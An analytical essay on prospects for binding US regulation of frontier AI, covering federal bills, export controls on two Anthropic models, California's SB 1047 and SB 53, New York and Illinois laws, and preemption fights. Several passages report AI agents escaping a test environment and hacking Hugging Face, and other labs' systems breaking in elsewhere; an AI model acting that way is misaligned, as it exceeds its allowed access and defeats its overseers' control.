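# Regulating frontier AI development in the United States: the prospects, and the cost of restricting innovation

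## What a binding restriction is, and why many think none will come

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and reason about almost any subject. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading ones. Since 2023, people inside and outside those companies have argued over whether the United States government should have the power to stop a firm from building or releasing such a model. Many observers say this will never happen. Many also say it would be a mistake, because the country would give up medicines, discoveries and income. The first claim is a forecast and the second is a judgement about what the country would lose, so evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

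### Promises, duties and restrictions

"The most capable models" is too loose for a statute, so legislators usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, sets it at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The bill defines any general-purpose model above that threshold as a frontier model, and any organization that has trained or started training one as a frontier developer. This method is attractive because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do. However, engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and the bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

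People in this debate use the word "regulation" for three quite different things.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company, and no court or agency can enforce it as law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a program in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their release. The program is voluntary, so a company can skip it without breaking the law.

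A binding duty is a legally enforceable obligation to publish, report, test or submit to audit. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (roughly, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), follow the plan, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would be a real burden, but no official could use them to stop a model.

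A binding restriction is a legally enforceable rule or power that can forbid or halt the training, internal use or release of a frontier model. Another part of the same bill would create one by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

That power exists only on paper, but the government has already imposed a narrower restriction. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what technology may go to foreigners, to two models that Anthropic had launched days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic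 disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A legal briefing, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

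The United States has already restricted a frontier model by force of law. A sceptic can still argue that no general or lasting restriction will come, which is the claim worth testing.

A promise can also be hard to distinguish from an order. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it said it was complying with a similar government request to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Although this was not an order, a company that has just seen a rival's product go offline may treat a request much like one.

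### How a restriction could become law

A bill normally starts in a committee of one of Congress's two chambers, and the committee can leave it there. LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill still in committee on September 9, seven weeks after its introduction. The House can pass a bill with a bare majority, but most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote because of the filibuster, so 41 senators can block them. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber pass the bill again. Bills not passed by the end of a Congress lapse, and the present Congress ends in January 2027.

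Legislators who doubt that a measure can become law on its own often attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress and the president can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense bill.

A president can also act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which instructs federal agencies and can draw only on powers that the Constitution or existing law already provides. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. President Biden issued a broad one on AI safety in October 2023. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that President Trump told officials soon after taking office in January 2025 to end Biden's measures on advanced models, and then issued a more cautious order of his own on June 2, 2026.

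States make law too, and Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that Republican and Democratic lawmakers were going ahead with AI regulation despite the president. However, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed the clause at laws in California, New York and Illinois. A milder form, floor preemption, displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

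### The infeasibility thesis

The case that no binding restriction will come is really six arguments. In their strongest form they run as follows.

1. A bill can die in too many places. Its supporters have to win in committee, on the House floor, among 60 senators and at the president's desk, while its opponents have to win only once.

2. Industry money is concentrated and public concern is diffuse. A few companies stand to lose billions from a restriction and will spend accordingly, whereas very few voters choose a candidate on this issue, however worried they say they are.

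3. An American restriction would not bind China. If the lead in AI decides economic and military power, no president will risk giving it up, whatever the dangers of the models themselves.

4. Officials lack the expertise to judge frontier models and the speed to keep up with them. New models appear every few months, and a rule that takes a year to write will fit systems that nobody uses any more.

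5. A company that receives an order to stop will go to court. Judges can strike down an order that goes beyond what Congress authorized, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told them to read unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency. A developer could also argue that the Constitution protects the publication of a model as speech.

6. The economy has come to depend on AI investment. A halt would hit growth and share prices at once, while its benefits would be uncertain and invisible, and no government volunteers for that trade.

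David Sacks, a technology investor and *All-In* podcast host who later advised President Trump on technology, made an early version of the last of these arguments. On the podcast in April 2023, he predicted that the country would "pursue AI at breakneck speed", even at the risk of a dystopian future, because it needed the productivity. "We have no choice now", he added. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks the hosts' forecasts against events, provides the transcript and scores this prediction as borne out. The current version of the argument relies on money already spent rather than on future productivity, and the same site cites reporting that by 2025 AI spending accounted for a substantial share of American growth. A halt would therefore be more painful than it would have been in 2023 but still possible, and the argument applies much more to a general halt than to an order against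 one company's model.

The China argument is the one that people in power use. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and in a submission to the White House the next month OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on this reasoning, quotes both. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of his testing order, which had asked for ninety days instead of thirty. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). On September 13 he said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, the Associated Press story on WSVN that includes the remark, also reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's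 warning against losing the country's edge to China.

Abiri thinks the argument is bad. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. He may well be right about policy, but this does not answer the infeasibility thesis, since a thin lead is likely to make politicians more nervous about slowing down. Abiri also holds that the argument persists because it serves companies and politicians. If he is right, that is a reason to expect them to keep making it.

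It is odd to cite President Trump as evidence that restriction is infeasible, though, because he was arguing that the country should not hold back. His view is evidence about what will happen only because he holds the veto, which he will lose in January 2029 at the latest. His remarks are also an unreliable guide to what his administration does. Within six weeks of cancelling the draft order, he had signed a shorter version, and his Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them again. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In the same post, which WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reproduces, he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", which implies that he sees restricting them as a choice open to him.

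Congress's record better supports the view that no binding restriction will come. The Associated Press story notes that lawmakers agree on the need for more guardrails, but "even narrow attempts at imposing rules have fallen apart over the years". In June, a bipartisan draft lost some of its natural supporters over a single provision, federal preemption, which Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This is good evidence about the prospects for legislation, but it is little guide to what an agency can do under existing law, and the June directive did not go through Congress.

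The evidence on money is thinner. In a May 2026 broadcast carried by WLRN (2026), an NPR reporter described President Trump as "still really cozy with tech leaders" while polls showed more Americans favoring regulation. That is evidence of access, but it is far from showing that money decides the outcome. The industry is also divided. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. Sacks answered that they should "go ahead" and stop pretending to need permission, in effect recommending a voluntary commitment instead of a binding restriction.

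The arguments about expertise and courts are weaker still as forecasts. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it perhaps "the height of policymaker hubris" to design a framework for so young a technology. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the duties of one new office, which would have to license private auditors, read every incident report, review the thresholds and advise on emergency orders. These doubts are reasons to expect a law to work badly, but Congress can pass it anyway. In June, Commerce acted within days of the models' launch, so speed was no obstacle. The soundness of its judgement is less certain. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that Anthropic maintained other public models had the same capability.

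The Cato essay calls for major AI policy to come from legislation rather than executive orders. A statute would largely meet that objection. The FRONTIER Act provides for a hearing, a burden of proof on the government and review by a federal court. A First Amendment challenge to a statute could still succeed, and nobody can predict with confidence how judges would rule.

### The cost thesis

The cost thesis is that even a feasible restriction would give up more than it saves. It relies on the idea of opportunity cost, the value of the benefits given up by choosing one option over another. Suppose that a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and a regulator delays it for one year to run extra tests. The opportunity cost of the tests is 1,000 lives. If the tests have a one-in-ten chance of catching a side effect that would have killed 20,000 people, they save 2,000 lives on average and are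 worth it. If the chance is one in a hundred, they save only 200 on average and are not worth it. The whole dispute about costs involves the same comparison between the benefits a restriction gives up and the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole made the case early, in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt. They had heard researchers at the Cleveland Clinic describe early detection of strokes and cancers and new treatments for Alzheimer's, and they warned that a pause might mean "delaying and foregoing these advances". But delaying advances is different from forgoing them, since a six-month pause would give up something like six months of benefits and a permanent ban would give up all of them. The Cato essay calls the cost of strangling the technology "incalculable", which is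 true in a sense but makes that cost hard to weigh against anything else.

The same essay also argues that advanced AI will "proceed apace" whatever rules Western countries enact. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that restrictions would stifle it. If the technology arrives regardless, most of its benefits arrive too, and a restriction would mainly forfeit the American share and some time. That loss may still be large, but it is smaller than losing the technology altogether.

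Neither thesis implies the other. The June directive was feasible, since it happened, and if critics are right that it gave Chinese developers valuable time, it was also harmful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, wants the United States and China to slow down together, and a person can think that wise without expecting it to happen. The two theses still affect each other in practice, because people who believe a restriction would be ruinous work to prevent one. The Cato essay calls overregulation a "grave threat", a warning there would be little reason to give if the chance of a restriction seemed negligible.

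### Near zero for what, from whom and by when

The claim that "the chance of a restriction is near zero" can be checked only if it specifies the restriction, the body that would impose it and a deadline. The chance that a federal agency would block some people's access to a frontier model by the end of 2026 is 100 percent, because Commerce did so in June. The chance that Congress will forbid all training of more capable models before its term ends in January 2027 has to be estimated separately. The AI Kill Switch Act is one of the proposals that fall between these two. It is a bipartisan bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress is more likely to grant such a power than an official is to then use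 it.

A forecast's deadline matters more than people tend to assume. Suppose the chance of some restriction is 3 percent each year, which most people would call near zero, and each year is independent of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one restriction is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent.

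## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed it

In August 2024 California's Assembly voted 48 to 16 for SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, that would have placed binding restrictions on frontier AI. The state Senate approved it by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, and the differences between those laws and the vetoed bill are good evidence of which restrictions state politicians will accept.

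### What SB 1047 would have done

The bill applied only to expensive models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could revise the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

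The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person doing the same would be committing a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

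Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy of it and build the capability for a "full shutdown". This capability, which news reports called a kill switch, was less drastic than that name suggests. The developer had to be able to stop the training run, the model and any modified copies under its own control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. No official could trigger a shutdown, since the developer set the conditions for one in its own protocol, which it then had to follow.

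SB 1047's strongest clause, which made the bill a binding restriction, applied after training. It barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it internally for anything except training and "reasonable evaluation", if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a modified copy would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not require a license or government approval. The developer made the first judgement about risk, and the attorney general could sue if he thought that judgement was wrong.

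In such a suit the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), damages, punitive damages and a penalty. For a violation that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for later violations. That meant at most $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest model under the bill, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model with a billion-dollar training run. Because an imminent threat was enough, a company could owe money before anybody had been hurt, which is unusual in liability law.

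The remaining provisions would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and would have barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model.

### The argument about innovation

OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. So did eight of California's members of Congress, an unusual intervention in a state matter (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, saying that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that some aspects remained "concerning or ambiguous to us". West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes that remark and reports Wiener's main reply to critics,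 that the dollar thresholds exempted most startups.

Wiener's reply is correct but incomplete. The bill would not have directly affected a company that could not spend $100 million on a training run. But a startup that builds on another company's model also depends on what large developers choose to release, and the bill's text gives the critics some support on this point. Its bar on release took account of modified copies, so a developer that wanted to publish a model for anyone to download would have had to judge what others might do with it after cheap fine-tuning. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing.

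The standard of "unreasonable risk" raises a similar problem. Nobody has a settled method for measuring the chance that a general-purpose model will help someone build a weapon. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, including how a developer's precautions compared with those of its rivals, but a company could not have known in advance how a judge would weigh them. This uncertainty would have caused some delay, though nobody knows how much because the bill never took effect.

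### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions, a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). According to Michigan Public (2024), he also thought the requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies in a global race.

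The objection about size is a reason to write a broader bill and hardly a reason to have none, as the blogger Zvi argues with some exasperation in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. It is also hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed a year later, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a size threshold creates false security, the second law creates more of it. Newsom did have a fair point about the fixed dollar amounts, since the bill would have missed a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train, however capable it was.

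An incident in July 2026 weakened the objection about settings. OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to City & State PA (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They were large general-purpose models and no customer was using them in a high-risk setting, so a law based only on where companies deploy their systems would not have covered the incident.

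SB 1047's strongest clause probably would not have prevented the incident, because it exempted evaluation. The state could have argued that a test in a poorly contained environment was not "reasonable", but only in a lawsuit after the fact. The duties to secure the model and take reasonable care were more relevant because they applied before training. The duty to report within 72 hours was also relevant, since it covered a model acting on its own in ways that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

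Newsom's concern about innovation is harder to test. California has attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes this both as about 90 percent of all American venture capital and as three times the total for every other state combined. Those figures cannot both be right, since 90 percent would be nine times the rest, but on either one California has not driven investors away. Because the milder law was in force throughout, this is decent evidence that disclosure duties do not scare off capital, but very little evidence of how a bar on release would affect investment. Half of the money was also linked to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prospects depend on much more than state policy.

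Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence and science, and he asked a group of academics to study the question. Legal Dive also reports Wiener's response that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with a smaller bill, SB 53. That July, his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten the bill around the recommendations of Newsom's experts. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026.

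SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's compute threshold but replaced its cost test with a revenue test, so the heaviest duties apply to developers that take in more than $500 million a year. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to the vetoed bill's "critical harm" and has roughly the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The causes it covers include expert-level help with weapons, autonomous crime and a model's escape from its developer's control.

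The safety protocol survived as a published "frontier AI framework". A large developer must explain how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and it faces a fine if it breaks its own commitments. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, that voluntary commitment becomes binding. But the company can also rewrite the framework, or promise less in the first place.

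The law also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection and its plan for a public computing cluster, but it weakened incident reporting. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours when there is imminent danger, whereas SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours in every case. The law added a requirement to publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model.

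SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's other major provisions: the bar on release, the required shutdown capability, outside audits, checks on the customers of computing clusters, and special liability for harm. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the smallest large developer earns in a day. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying surely mattered, but Newsom's experts had also recommended an approach based on disclosure, so the industry was pushing for an approach the governor already favored.

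*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) offers the best defense of the result. Officials risk locking in bad rules if they regulate early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that the state can check and lawmakers can use in later laws. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the law capturing the evidence that matters.

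### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York, like California, moved from a strict proposal to a weaker law, but it did so within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

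Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53 but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which California had dropped. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that Illinois is the first state to require such an audit, and that both parties, safety advocates and parts of the industry supported the bill. The audits and most other duties begin in 2028, which gives companies ample time to prepare.

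Audits depend on the quality of the auditors, which two further California bills address. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defense against suits for injury or property damage. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither draft would have let an official stop a model. SB 813 might even have made developers less cautious, because certification would have protected them from lawsuits they now worry about.

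| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Main start date | Can an official stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, annual audit, 72-hour incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training computation cost, then 30%, plus damages | None | Yes, by suing for an injunction |
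| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, 15-day incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Published framework, 72-hour incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus annual independent audits and 72-hour incident reports | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek | January 1, 2028 | No |

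The three enacted laws impose binding duties on developers but do not restrict which models they may release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it, reports on time and (in Illinois) passes its audits may release any model.

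### Enforcement and the suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face hack was the first serious test of SB 53, but the state concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reports. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

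California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore turned to older laws. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose title page does not mention SB 53, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community.

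The state makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant watch, while it removed safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is that the testing itself endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

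OpenAI answers that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The argument has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, but it works better as a complaint about fairness than as a defense. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI also cites the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims or OpenAI's response.

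Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount. If it counted every misled user as a violation, a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion for each entity. The injunction is still the more important request. A judge who forbade OpenAI to test certain models until it had adequate containment would be using laws not written for AI to impose a binding restriction.

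### Could liability do the work of a statute?

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, because they must pay for the harm they cause, and it doesn't require legislators to decide in advance which models are safe. California has made liability suits easier. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

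California is not alone. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press. Florida sued on June 1, alleging negligence, strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness) and public nuisance, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, so legal action by state attorneys general does not depend on one party. It also avoids most of the stages at which a bill can fail.

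Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI even before the hack, through a binding agreement that did not prevent it. He cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under that agreement, which required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

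But liability is poorly suited to the largest risks. A company can pay only what it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Lawsuits are also slow. By the time a court decides whether OpenAI's testing in July 2026 was a nuisance, OpenAI will be testing quite different models. And a judge deciding a nuisance claim has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct, so the dispute over forgone benefits arises in court too. California argues that unsafe testing has little value of its own, but that would be much harder to argue about a finished model with hundreds of millions of users.

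Lawsuits are therefore unlikely to produce a general limit on frontier AI, but they may well lead to a court order against one company over one practice.

### Stripped out, or built up?

One reading of this history is that opposition removes every restriction before a bill becomes law. The veto of SB 1047 ended its bar on release, and negotiations over the RAISE Act removed a second bar, though in both cases a legislature had already voted for it. Two cases are not many, but they occurred in the two states where a restriction would be expected to have the best chance.

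On the other reading, each round leaves stronger duties in force. Before 2026 no state had a frontier law in effect. California now requires incident reports within 15 days, New York will require them within 72 hours, and Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. Ziosi expects SB 53 to need strengthening, especially on incident reporting. The November 2026 elections may make that easier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped six governorships and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

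The record supports both readings, because one concerns duties, which have grown, and the other concerns restrictions, which have not. People who expect the duties to lead to restrictions usually argue that disclosure will reveal dangers that justify a stronger law. SB 53 has not worked that way so far. The most alarming number in the California complaint came from the attorney general's investigation, and much of the rest came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

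The argument that these bills must be stripped down to become law generalizes from two governors' decisions. SB 1047 passed both chambers by three to one. It failed because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and his term ends in January 2027.

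## The campaign to stop states from regulating AI

Before California enacted its milder law, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The moratorium would have preempted state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws put it in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills are exempt from the filibuster. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to concern federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A state could receive the money only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws.

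On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition in Washington to overriding the states. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to keep the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed. The measure's failure is more telling because it needed only a simple majority, while a separate bill would need 60 votes.

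House Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, with President Trump's encouragement, but gave up in early December 2025 after members of both parties objected. Attaching preemption to a must-pass bill makes opponents more reluctant to vote no, but it does not lower the number of votes needed.

### An order to sue the states

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. The list was to guide lawsuits by a new Justice Department task force and determine which states would lose access to billions of dollars in broadband funding (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). The funding at stake was the "non-deployment" money from a federal program to extend internet access, meaning what is left after a state has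 paid to build networks.

The funding condition is legally doubtful. Congress created the broadband program without making its money depend on a state's AI laws, and the Supreme Court has long required Congress to state such conditions clearly. A state that lost money would have a reasonable case. But the threat can work even if no state sues, because a legislator in a rural state may decide that a disclosure law isn't worth risking the money.

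Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated the order's claim that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

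None of this changed any state's law. The Constitution gives itself, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. Federal regulations can also displace state law, but only where Congress has authorized an agency to issue them. An executive order that only announces a national policy cannot. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the federal laws on airlines and vehicle emissions, in which Congress itself limited what states could do. Under the order, a state law is blocked only if the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues and a judge grants an injunction.

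The White House went back to Congress on March 20, 2026, with a legislative framework that recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force. By issuing it, the administration effectively conceded that lawsuits would not produce a uniform national rule.

Proposals in Congress have since become less ambitious. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would have frozen state AI laws for three years instead of ten. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. By November, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were changing its preemption clause to the milder floor preemption.

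### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The campaign against state laws had its clearest success in Utah, without a statute or a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill closely resembled California's SB 53 and used essentially the same compute and revenue thresholds.

The Utah proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies running a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The duties would have been binding, but they would not have given Utah the power to stop a model.

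A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

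The word "unfixable" suggests that officials objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all, even a state run by their own party and even through disclosure. If they had objected only to a particular deadline or penalty, they could have asked for an amendment. But the letter predates the export controls and the summer's hacking incidents, so it may not describe the administration's view today.

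Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on June 23 with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many factors affect a primary, so the result does not prove that Utah Republicans voted for AI regulation, but it shows that a Republican can defy the White House on this subject and win easily. Fiefia will reintroduce his bill as a member of the state Senate, where it failed.

### What judges have decided so far

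The Justice Department has backed challenges to state AI laws in at least two cases. Elon Musk's company xAI brought both cases, and neither concerned a law on frontier AI.

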